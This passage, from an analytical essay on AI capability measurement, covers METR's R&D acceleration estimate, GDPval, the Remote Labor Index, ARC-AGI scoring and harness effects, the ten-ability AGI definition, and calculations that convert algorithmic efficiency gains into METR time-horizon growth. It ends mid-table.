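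METR looked at Anthropic's pace of progress instead of success on tasks, because new models should improve faster than before if AI is automating research. Between August and October 2026, METR examined internal data and interviewed staff. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the factor could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) also gives a narrower result based on Anthropic's own capability index, 1.9× (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

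METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI. If that is right, AI accounted for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9 and would alone have raised the pace to about 1.7×. That is a large effect, but far smaller than the 12× that some employees estimated for their own work in informal polls. METR gave those polls little weight, partly because speeding up one person's work doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor.

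The attribution to AI is hard for outsiders to check. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was confident that faster growth in compute didn't cause the acceleration, but Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of it. METR also warned that the index measures easily verified tasks and that progress during the comparison period may have been unusually slow. The assessment is still more direct evidence on the automation argument than a task score, because it measures whether AI help leads to better models sooner.

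### GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

If AGI is defined by the ability to do most economic work, tests for it must cover more than software. OpenAI's GDPval (2025) covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US economic output. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, such as drafting a legal brief or preparing a care plan for a patient. Other professionals from the same occupation then compared the AI's work with a human expert's, without knowing which was which. The score is the share of comparisons in which the AI's work wins or ties.

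When OpenAI introduced the test in September 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest, at 47.6%, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5 at 38.8%. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83.0% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. The company has since changed the test. thezvi's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* lists an internal version 2 among the benchmarks in the launch charts for GPT-6.2, and scores on the new version aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones.

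GDPval is the only test here that covers such a wide range of occupations and uses a human professional as the standard for every task. A model that won nearly all the comparisons could produce much of what office workers deliver. But each task comes with its files and complete instructions, and the AI submits its work once. GDPval therefore leaves out a good part of many of these jobs, which is finding out what a client wants or noticing that the request is a mistake. The graders also agreed only about 71% of the time, so part of a high score may reflect their taste.

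A score of 83% also does not mean that AI can do 83% of the work. As METR notes, GDPval also combines win rates with the cost of producing, reviewing and redoing the work. Suppose a task costs $400 when a person does it, an AI attempt costs $1, and an expert charges $100 to check the result. If 48% of attempts are good enough and a person redoes the rest, the expected cost is $101 + 0.52 × $400 = $309 per task, a saving of 23%. If 83% are good enough, the saving is 58%. If all of them are but an expert still has to check each one, the saving is 75%.

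A month after GDPval, the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI published the Remote Labor Index. Mazeika and colleagues collected 240 projects that freelancers had completed, mostly work advertised on platforms like Upwork. Each project included the client's brief, the input files and the finished product. Human evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent, Manus, passed on 2.5% of the projects. Claude Opus 4.5 later raised the best score to 3.75%, but that result predates the models of 2026, so it is a poor guide to what current models can do.

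| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | Professionals write them from experience | Freelancers' finished projects |
| Human time | About 7 hours on average | About 29 hours on average, median 11.5 |
| Typical products | Reports, spreadsheets, slides | 3D models, video, architectural plans, games |
| Graders' question | Which version is better? | Would a client accept the AI's version? |
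| Best first score | 47.6% | 2.5% |

The kind of work probably explains more of the difference in scores than the length of the projects does. Many of the freelance projects require an AI to produce and inspect video, sound or three-dimensional objects, and agents of 2025 were much better at documents and spreadsheets. Length alone could account for the first gap. If a project had five parts, each with a 48% chance of being good enough, all five would succeed only 2.5% of the time (0.48⁵). But at GPT-5.2's later score of 70.9% per part, the same calculation gives 18%, far above the 3.75% that Opus 4.5 reached at about the same time.

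Of the two, the Remote Labor Index comes closer to satisfying the automation argument, because passing means delivering a complete project of the kind that clients pay for. A system that passed on nearly all 240 projects could replace a wide range of remote freelancers. Failure is harder to interpret, because a model may, for example, lack software for watching the video it has edited, which developers could fix without any great advance in intelligence. The projects also lean towards design and media, while most remote employees do other work and few work from a single brief.

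All-or-nothing grading can also keep scores low through a long period of progress, then make them rise sharply. In the five-part example, raising the success rate for each part from 20% to 48% lifts the score from almost zero to 2.5%, while going from 48% to 90% lifts it to 59%. A low score is therefore weak evidence that AGI is far away, unless the success rate on individual parts has also stopped improving.

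*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) tested six much newer models on real tasks from Hong's workplace, Epoch AI. None of them, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two models with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. One small research organisation can't represent the economy, but its staff know better than an outside grader whether they could have used the work.

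## Benchmarks of learning new skills and of breadth

Tests of paid work measure what an AI system can already do. Some researchers think a test for AGI should instead measure how well a system learns things that nobody prepared it for. Others would check whether a system has the full range of mental abilities of an educated adult.

### Intelligence as efficient learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argued that a machine's skill at a task is poor evidence of its intelligence. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have a general ability to learn that they could have used on something else. A chess program may have no such ability, because its developers can give it as much skill as they like through built-in knowledge or unlimited training data.

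He therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Schematically, a system's result on one task is

skill × generalization difficulty ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

and its intelligence is the average over a chosen set of tasks, weighted by how much we value each one.

Chollet defined the last three quantities using the length of the shortest computer program that solves the task well enough, here called the solution program. Prior knowledge is the share of the solution program that the untrained system already accounts for. Experience is the relevant new information the system receives in training, divided by the solution program's length. Generalization difficulty is the share of the solution program still missing given both the untrained system and the shortest program that does best on the training examples. It is zero if repeating what worked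 in training is enough to pass the test.

Suppose two systems reach the same skill on a task with a generalization difficulty of 0.6, and both start with prior knowledge of 0.1. One needs experience of 0.2 and the other 0.5. The formula multiplies the first system's skill by 0.6 ÷ (0.1 + 0.2) = 2 and the second's by 0.6 ÷ (0.1 + 0.5) = 1, so the first is twice as intelligent on this task. Nobody can calculate these numbers exactly for a real system, because no general method finds the shortest program. The formula is more useful as a guide to designing tests.

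Chollet's definition of intelligence doesn't include compute. He listed computational efficiency separately, along with time, energy and risk, as something one could add. A new algorithm can therefore improve compute efficiency without improving how efficiently the system learns from experience, or the reverse. If it reaches the old score on the same data with half the operations, the compute-equivalent gain is 2×, but the system has learned no more from its experience. If it reaches that score with half the data but goes over the data twice as often, the compute-equivalent gain is 1×, even though the system learns more efficiently from experience.

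Later records in the NanoGPT speedrun needed far fewer training tokens, as well as fewer operations, than earlier ones. But the test text comes from the same collection as the training text, so the speedrun requires little of the generalization that Chollet cares about.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, questions Chollet's definition. It grants that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that intelligence is only that. Chollet himself didn't claim that his definition was the only correct one. The choice of definition matters for AGI because a system that learns inefficiently could still do most jobs if developers paid to train it for each one. It would then meet a definition based on economically valuable work, but not Chollet's.

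### Three versions of ARC-AGI

Chollet published his definition with a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (now called ARC-AGI-1). Each task shows about three pairs of small coloured grids. The same hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, perhaps by completing a symmetrical pattern or extending a line until it bounces off an obstacle. The test-taker gets a new first grid and must draw the second one exactly. The tasks require no language or school knowledge, only what Chollet thinks people have from birth, such as a sense of objects, small numbers and simple geometry.

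He later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs contests on the test and has released two harder versions. The table is based mostly on *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026).

| | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 2019 | March 2025 | March 2026 |
| Task | Infer a rule from a few pairs of grids | The same, with several reasoning steps | Work out an unexplained game by playing it |
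| Typical human time | 30 seconds | 5 minutes | A few minutes for most games |
| Score | Share of tasks solved | Share of tasks solved | Levels completed and actions used, compared with people |
| Early AI result | About 20% (2020 contest) | 24% (2025 contest) | 0.5% (best model at release) |

Scores on ARC-AGI-1 stayed low the longest. The 2020 winner used brute-force search through hand-written operations, and *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey, reports little improvement on that winner's score until 2024. That year a contest entry reached 53.5% with test-time training, which adjusts a model's weights during the test. Results from OpenAI's o1 and o3 then showed that reasoning at length also helped. Making language models larger without these methods had barely raised scores, which ARC Prize regards as evidence that the test measured something other than memorised knowledge.

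ARC Prize also claims that the test has predictive power, because it detected reasoning models just before they transformed programming. That is a single case, whereas Chollet wanted researchers to establish the statistical relationship between success on a test and success on a range of real tasks.

The 24% on ARC-AGI-2 came from an Nvidia team using a model with 4 billion parameters, under the contest's tight limits on computing resources. Large commercial models also improved quickly during 2025, but ARC Prize suspects that some of this improvement came from training on similar puzzles. A developer can have a model invent puzzles, solve them and check the solutions, then train it on the successful reasoning, and repeat this millions of times. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3, the model correctly translated numbers into ARC's colours, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor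 the colour code. This shows that Gemini 3 had learned from ARC data, but not how many points it gained as a result. Chollet had said in 2019 that nobody should be able to achieve a high score just by generating training data, and the first two versions of ARC-AGI no longer seem to meet that condition.

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with simple games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells. The player gets no instructions and has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. For each completed level, the score is

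level score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)²

with a small, capped bonus for beating the human figure. If people typically need 10 actions and a model needs 20, it gets 25%. If it needs 50, it gets 4%, and ARC Prize stops the attempt there. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels the last is worth five times the first.

Squaring makes the score hard to interpret. A model that finishes all five levels but takes twice as many actions as humans gets 25%, while one that matches humans on the first three levels and then gets stuck gets 40%.

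*ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's report on its previous contest, describes action efficiency as learning efficiency. Action efficiency matches part of Chollet's formula, since each action is a piece of experience. But the score doesn't count compute, as *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out, so a model may use any amount between two moves. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* shows cost separately, on the other axis of its chart. The score also doesn't account for what the model learned before the first move, which Chollet would count as prior knowledge. ARC Prize tries to limit the advantage of prior knowledge by keeping most of the games private and making them unlike the public ones.

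The claim that humans solve 100% of the games reflects how ARC Prize chose them. Ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize considered it for the test only if at least two of them finished every level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average human tester scored 48%.

### One model, 62.7% and 99.9%

In July 2026 OpenAI's best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI investigated the low score and found that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move. Sol could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but the harness dropped the oldest part of this record when it grew too long. OpenAI changed two settings so that the model kept its reasoning and summarised long histories. Sol's score on the public games, which are easier, rose from 13.3% to 38.3%,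 and it wrote a sixth as many tokens.

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, ARC Prize tested it both ways on a private set. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface and lets it carry notes forward. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score and total cost for each level of reasoning effort, including these four:

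| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

The harness affected Astra's performance more than the reasoning effort did. Astra did better with the adapter at the lowest effort setting than without the adapter at the highest.

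In the table, scoring at least 62.7% cost $26,098 when Astra used the Standard harness and at most $17,332 when it used the other, an efficiency gain of at least 1.5× with no change to the model's weights. The gain for scoring 90% is undefined, because Astra never reached that score with the Standard harness. Counting only training compute would show no gain.

OpenAI said on its launch page that Astra had saturated the test with a score of 99.9%. Many news reports compared this with Sol's 7.8%, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the two scores come from different harnesses, and admits that TNW's own coverage had made the same mistake. On the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still an enormous gain. Sol's closest equivalent to an adapter score is the 38.3%, which comes from the easier public games.

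OpenAI argues that a test should use the settings customers get, because otherwise it measures the harness as much as the model. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the standard conditions, and that these conditions also make comparisons between companies fair. ARC Prize now publishes results for both setups.

I think OpenAI has the better argument when the comparison is with people, who don't forget their reasoning after every move. The adapter also gives the model no hints about the games. But ARC Prize has good reason to keep harnesses that do give hints off its official leaderboard, since much of the intelligence in those systems comes from the programmer. With one such harness, from researchers at Duke, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one public game but stayed at 0% on another.

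With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the typical person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands a game, it plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected AI to need many more moves than people, even in games it could solve.

Measured by cost, however, Astra was less efficient than the human testers. That run cost about $315 per game over the 55 games in the private set used, while ARC Prize paid its testers about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses. Astra therefore needed half the experience but about 25 times the money. ARC Prize also priced the electricity that a tester's brain uses, at less than a tenth of a cent per game, which would make Astra nearly half a million times as expensive. That ratio isn't very meaningful, because it compares a commercial price with the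 cost of electricity alone, but it shows how much "as efficiently as a human" depends on what one counts.

ARC Prize does not call Astra an AGI, and says it made clear at launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The games have fixed rules and a definite end, unlike most of life, so failure on ARC-AGI-3 counts against a claim of AGI but success doesn't establish it. Astra's result still removes an argument that ARC Prize made in the spring, when every leading model scored below 1%.

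### Ten abilities of an educated adult

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead starts from breadth, defining AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It measures this with ten broad abilities taken from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from a century of human ability tests. Each ability is worth 10 points, and a total of 100 means AGI.

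| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning on new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving from long-term memory | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The total more than doubled, but three abilities didn't improve. Both models scored zero for storing long-term memories, which includes recalling yesterday's conversation or following a new procedure that a colleague explained earlier in the week. Hendrycks and colleagues consider this gap perhaps the most important obstacle to AGI. Developers work around it by giving the model a very long text to read each time, but Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that this can work for tasks that build on days or weeks of experience.

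The adapter's effect on ARC-AGI-3 supports their view that memory matters a great deal. It also shows how much a workaround can achieve, at least within a single game. An employer may not care whether an assistant remembers through its weights or through good notes, but a game that lasts a few minutes can't test whether notes still work after a month on the job.

Several critics object to the equal weights. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, notes that a system scoring 90% on speed and 0% on memory storage still gets 9 points from the two combined, and doubts that a system unable to retain anything new should be called generally intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues largely agree, warning that a system could score 90 overall and still have a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing all ten scores instead of only the total.

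*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) also uses geometric means, in which strong abilities can't make up for one near zero. But a geometric mean that includes a zero is itself zero, so the zero has to be replaced with a small number, and the result depends on which number is used. GPT-5 scores 0% on memory storage. If that is counted as 1%, the geometric mean of its ten abilities is about 39%, and if it is counted as 0.01%, the mean is about 24%. The ordinary average is 57%. For forecasting, the ten separate scores are more useful than any of these averages, because a trend in an average can continue for years while the weakest ability stays at zero.

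Different graders may also give the same model different total scores, because Hendrycks and colleagues specified tasks rather than a fixed set of questions. GPT-5 is now more than a year old, so its profile may no longer describe the leading models.

### What expert exams can show

Expert exams such as Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath are much harder for most people than anything in ARC-AGI or the ten-ability battery, but Chollet's argument implies that scores on them are weaker evidence about AGI. When a person solves a research-level mathematics problem, we infer general intelligence because we know roughly how people learn to do that. An AI might have reached the same answer through a huge amount of training on mathematics.

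ARC Prize thinks current reasoning models can automate a field if the underlying model knows enough about it and answers can be checked exactly during training. Mathematics meets both conditions unusually well. A high score on FrontierMath may therefore show what these models can do in favourable fields but little about what they can do in others. Hendrycks and colleagues give such exams little weight for a different reason, which is that no ordinary educated adult could pass them.

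The reply is that a model can't solve an open problem by memorising the answer. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath's hardest tier and has helped solve long-standing open problems. It also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, an old problem about networks, when the same model scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI took this mismatch as a sign that something was wrong with the test, and its experiment with the two settings partly supported this view.

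But even with those settings, Sol scored below OpenAI's estimate for the average human tester, who presumably couldn't have solved the conjecture. Sol's results in 2026 therefore also support Chollet, because they show that a model can be far ahead of people in advanced mathematics and still be worse than them at learning an unfamiliar game.

How much expert exams bear on AGI depends on the route to AGI one has in mind. If AGI requires learning any skill as easily as people do, the exams are weak evidence. They're better evidence for the narrower claim that AI could soon automate research in fields where answers are easy to check. These fields include parts of AI research, which a system could speed up even if it couldn't remember earlier conversations.

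### What an efficiency rate on these tests would need

Ho and colleagues, Gundlach and colleagues, and Scher calculated the best-known yearly rates of efficiency improvement from loss or from broad sets of benchmark scores, not from ARC-AGI alone or Hendrycks's total score. A rate based on learning new skills or on breadth could be very different.

Astra's improvement over the model it replaced depends on the benchmark. According to TNW, Astra scored 61 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index at launch, the same as its predecessor. Unless Astra used less training compute, a study based on that index would find no algorithmic progress between the two models. On ARC-AGI-3 with the Standard harness, however, the score rose eightfold.

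To measure a rate of algorithmic progress, researchers would have to keep the harness fixed, and ideally report one rate with preserved reasoning and one without. They would also need private tasks that neither the old model nor the new one had practised for. Otherwise they might attribute an improvement to better algorithms when it came from training on millions of invented puzzles.

Specialised systems would also distort the catch-up rate. *Explore Before You Solve* (2026) mentions a model with only 7 million parameters that scored about 45% on ARC-AGI-1, not far below the 2024 contest result, but about 8% on ARC-AGI-2. A catch-up rate that included this model might look very high on ARC-AGI-1, but it would reflect the resources needed to solve one kind of puzzle rather than those needed for a general ability to learn.

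The formula that Ho and colleagues used for the ECI would have a more basic problem, because it divides by k, the capability that extra compute adds. Scaling up non-reasoning language models did little to raise ARC-AGI-1 scores, so k may be close to zero on such a test. If k were 0.02 instead of 0.168, an improvement of 0.3 units would be worth 3.3 million times the compute instead of about 6 times. Such a large number would mainly mean that more compute was never a practical substitute for the new method. Finding out whether k is that small would require testing a family of models that differ only in size.

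Researchers outside the companies would also need to know how much compute each model used, including for post-training, and developers rarely publish those figures. In *AI #197*, thezvi reports that OpenAI has shared the perplexity of its base models over time. That data may help with rates based on text prediction, but not with these tests.

Hendrycks's total score is hard to use as a threshold for comparing compute, because old and new models might reach the same total, such as 57 points, with different strengths. Efficiency gains in memory storage can't be measured yet because the score there is still zero.

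Researchers could instead measure efficiency in Chollet's sense by comparing how many actions two models need on the levels both complete. If the older model needs 60 actions and the newer one 20, the newer one learns from a third as much experience, regardless of what either cost to run. Researchers would have few levels to compare, though, because GPT-5.5 scored only 0.4% on ARC-AGI-3. The count would also leave out the models' training, which makes up most of their experience.

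## Converting an efficiency rate into progress on another measure

A forecaster who wants to know what a sixfold cut in training compute means for another measure, such as the length of the programming tasks a model can complete, has to convert it in two steps. First, she converts the efficiency gain into a rise in a capability index at fixed training compute. Then she converts that rise into a change on the target measure. METR's time horizon is a convenient target because Ho and colleagues published an equation linking it to the capability scale behind the ECI.

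### From saved compute to longer tasks

If g is the yearly efficiency gain and k is the capability that extra compute buys, better algorithms raise capability at fixed compute by

Δb = k × ln(g)

This calculation reverses the one behind the sixfold estimate, so it returns the rise of 0.297 units a year. It assumes that k is the same at every scale and that the developer uses the saved compute for a stronger model. Otherwise, the developer only gets the old capability with less compute.

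For the second step, Ho and colleagues fitted this equation, where C is capability:

time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

Raising C by Δb therefore multiplies the horizon by exp(3.69 × Δb). This assumes that a given rise in the index lengthens the horizon by the same factor whether it comes from better algorithms or more compute, and that the equation still holds for models stronger than those used to fit it.

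Algorithms alone: exp(3.69 × 0.297) ≈ 3.0× a year

Whole trend: exp(3.69 × 0.55) ≈ 7.6× a year

Algorithms alone would double horizons every 7.6 months, or roughly triple them each year, compared with a doubling about every four months for the whole trend. The paper's main text gives five months for the latter, but the calculation in its footnote gives four. The remaining factor of 2.5 a year comes mostly from larger training runs. The threefold figure is calculated from results by Ho and colleagues, who published the 0.297 and the equation but didn't combine them.

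The horizon figure is also steadier than the efficiency figure that goes into it:

| Family used for k | Δb per year | Yearly compute gain | Yearly horizon gain at fixed compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.26 | 4× | 2.6× |
| Llama | 0.30 | 5× | 3.0× |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.40 | 20× | 4.4× |

Combining the two steps gives a horizon gain of g^(3.69 × k). A lower k raises g but reduces the exponent, so much of the error in k cancels. The exponent is 0.74 for Llama 2 and 0.44 for Llama 3.1.

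The statistical error in Δb doesn't cancel. Ho and colleagues estimate that the yearly rise at fixed compute is between 0.1 and 0.5 units, or a horizon gain of 1.4× to 6.3×. They also compared models that used roughly equal compute, which avoids k. The median rise was about 0.4 units a year, or 4.4× in horizon, though individual trends ranged from 0.1 to 1.6 units.

The cancellation also fails if g and k come from different studies. With k at 0.168, the older threefold rate becomes a horizon gain of 2.0× a year, Scher's median of 16× becomes 5.6×, and his headline 60× becomes 12.7×. The 60× rate can't be a frontier rate, because a 12.7× gain exceeds the whole trend of 7.6× even without any growth in compute. The 16× rate can't be one either, because training compute growing 4.1× a year would add another factor of 2.4, for a total of over 13×. Both are catch-up rates and don't belong in this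 calculation.

### How well the index predicts horizons

To test the equation, Ho and colleagues fitted the line to a random sample of about 60% of the models with measured horizons and checked it against the rest. The R² was 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect prediction of the logarithm of the horizon. This is a good fit, but both measures rose steadily over the same years, so a model's release date alone would probably have predicted its horizon fairly well.

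Single benchmarks usually do worse. Only 18 of the 38 benchmarks shared at least five models with METR's data, and the median R² among them was 0.62. GPQA Diamond reached 0.75, and FrontierMath reached 0.97, but with only about ten models. For SWE-bench Verified and LiveBench the R² was negative, meaning that guessing the average horizon for every model would have been more accurate. The SWE-bench Verified result is surprising because the benchmark tests software work, as do most of METR's tasks, and it shows that a benchmark can closely resemble the target and still be a poor basis for a conversion.

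Newer models allow a rough check of the equation. Epoch AI scales the published ECI so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. On the original scale they are at 1.81 and 2.65, so one unit is about 24 points, and the equation implies that the horizon doubles with every 4.5 points. When Epoch AI launched the index, its rule of thumb was one doubling per 5 points. The table compares METR's measurements with the horizons that the equation gives for ECI scores Epoch AI published in 2026.

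| Model | ECI | Predicted 50% horizon | Measured 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 126.2 | 4.5 minutes | 4 minutes |
| o1 | 142.7 | 58 minutes | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | 3.0 hours | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 150.0 | 3.0 hours | 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 155.0 | 6.5 hours | 12 hours |

Opus 4.6 is the fairest test because it came out after the fit. Its predicted time horizon is about half the measured value but within METR's wide confidence interval. GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 have nearly the same ECI score but quite different time horizons. An error of up to a factor of two therefore seems normal for a single model. At the recent pace, a factor of two is about four months of progress.

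In *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, a statistical consultant refitted the relation in 2026 using Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. The fit for the 50% horizon has an R² above 0.99 and predicts 40.3 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. METR could hardly have confirmed this, because the longest task in its suite takes 30 hours. The 80% horizon was within the suite's range. The predicted value was 5.5 hours, and METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes (Naam gives about 4 hours).

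The miss is less damaging than it looks because METR had tested an early version of the model, whereas the index score was for the version that Anthropic launched in April. The AI Security Institute found a substantial gap between the two versions on some hacking tests, and the consultant thinks they may have differed in software ability too. The follow-up post, *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI*, found another source of error. Anthropic had apparently recalculated its scores using 11 evaluations instead of 25. Refitting the line to the new scores lowered the predictions for Mythos Preview to 33.8 hours at 50% and 4.6 hours at 80%, although the model was the same.

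Progress in one field can also outpace the general trend. In Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 on an index of hacking benchmarks, while GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. Converting an average efficiency rate into hacking ability would miss such differences.

### A second estimate, without the index

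Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, relate horizons directly to effective compute:

horizon = constant × (effective compute)^0.454

Ten times the effective compute therefore makes the horizon 2.8 times as long. Whitfill and colleagues estimated the exponent from two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. They ran the Llama models on METR's tasks, less carefully than METR normally does, and also inferred horizons from benchmark scores. A single exponent explained about 91% of the variation within each group of results, and 95% after they adjusted for how efficiently each training run split its compute between parameters and data.

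Converting through the index gives a higher exponent, 3.69 × 0.168 = 0.62. Much of the difference probably comes from the choice of models. Estimating k from Llama 3.1 alone gives 0.44, and estimating it from Qwen 2.5 alone gives 0.55.

Whitfill and colleagues then estimated algorithmic progress by working backwards from the growth of horizons:

growth in ln(algorithmic efficiency) = growth in ln(horizon) ÷ 0.454 − growth in ln(training compute)

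The result is 1.265 a year, or a gain of about 3.5× (95% interval 1.9× to 37×). Unlike the threefold rate based on prediction loss, this estimate includes post-training. Putting 3.5× back into the power law gives a horizon gain of 1.8× a year at fixed training compute, well below the 3.0× from the index.

The gap depends largely on the years covered. Horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, or 3.3× a year. At that rate, the formula implies that training compute grew about 3.9× a year. If compute grows at the same rate but horizons grow 7.6× a year, as the ECI trend since 2023 implies, the formula gives an algorithmic gain of about 23×, close to the 20× that Ho and colleagues got from Llama 3.1. The horizon gain at fixed compute becomes 4.1×. The close match between 3.5× and the older threefold rate therefore depends on an average that includes years before reasoning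 models existed.

"Fixed compute" in the 3.0× figure means that one developer keeps its training runs the same size while the field as a whole continues to expand its experiments. The figure doesn't apply if everyone's compute stops growing. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, so algorithmic progress slows when the compute for experiments grows more slowly. If growth in all research compute halves, growth in the horizon halves too. When researchers' labour is added to the model, the same slowdown in compute cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

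Using OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028, Whitfill and colleagues estimate that AI will reach a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. They also find weak evidence that extra compute helps less at larger scales. If so, a one-week horizon at 50% reliability would be delayed by seven years instead of two. The model excludes by design the possibility that AI researchers speed up algorithmic progress without more compute, so these dates carry little weight for readers who expect that.

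### One acceleration, four measures

A conversion that works in one period may fail in the next if a new method helps one measure more than another. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used data from 2023 onwards to test whether the pace of progress had changed on four measures. For each measure, it fitted eight curves to the earlier data, ranging from a straight line to a curve that becomes infinite on a finite date, and checked how well they predicted the next six months.

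Progress accelerated on the ECI, on the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and on an index of mathematics benchmarks. On all three, one straight line for reasoning models and another for the rest fit the data best. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. According to Epoch AI, the frontier on the ECI has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason.

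The fourth measure, an index based on the coding benchmark WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. If this is correct, a one-point gain on the ECI has corresponded to less than half as much progress on WeirdML since reasoning models arrived as it did before (6 ÷ 14 = 43%), and any earlier conversion between the two is badly out of date. Epoch AI suggests that the benchmark's rules may be the reason, because models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and developers haven't focused their reinforcement learning on work under such limits. But WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed an acceleration.

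The three measures that accelerated focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning works well, so their agreement is weak evidence of a general speedup. Epoch AI also can't tell which change caused the acceleration, because developers began using reasoning tokens, more reinforcement learning and more inference compute within the same few months.

Even measures that accelerated together may have accelerated by different amounts. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts the acceleration at 90% for the ECI and 40% for METR's horizon. If the logarithm of the horizon were a fixed linear function of the ECI, the two percentages would be equal. Taken literally, they imply that each ECI point has added about a quarter less to the logarithm of the horizon since 2024. However, the analysis dates the two accelerations six months apart, and Opus 4.6 had a longer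 horizon than the equation predicted, which suggests the opposite.

### The same progress on two scales

Even an exact conversion can support opposite conclusions, depending on how the result is expressed. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) asks whether developers with a fixed budget will eventually match frontier developers whose spending grows exponentially. Both groups benefit from better algorithms and cheaper chips, but the frontier developers' effective compute grows faster.

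Suppose it grows by a factor of a each year for the small developer and b for the frontier one, with b larger than a. If P(C) is performance at effective compute C, and both start from C₀, the gap after t years is

gap = P(bᵗ × C₀) − P(aᵗ × C₀)

Fogelson and colleagues call a measure "meek" if this gap always shrinks to zero eventually, and "mighty" if it doesn't. Any measure with an upper limit is meek, because both developers approach the same limit. Under fairly mild conditions, a measure without an upper limit is meek only if it grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. If P = ln(ln(C)), the gap settles at a constant. If P = ln(C), the gap is t × (ln b − ln a), so it widens every year.

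By this criterion, test scores are "meek", while the ECI and the time horizon are "mighty". Yet a success rate and a time horizon can describe the same models. Suppose two developers both start with a horizon of one hour. One never increases its training compute and gets only the 3.0× a year from algorithms, while the other follows the full 7.6× trend. When β is 0.69 in METR's equation, a model's odds of success on a one-hour task equal its horizon in hours.

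| Year | Horizon, fixed compute | Horizon, growing compute | Success on one-hour tasks, fixed | Success on one-hour tasks, growing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 1 hour | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 3 hours | 7.6 hours | 75% | 88% |
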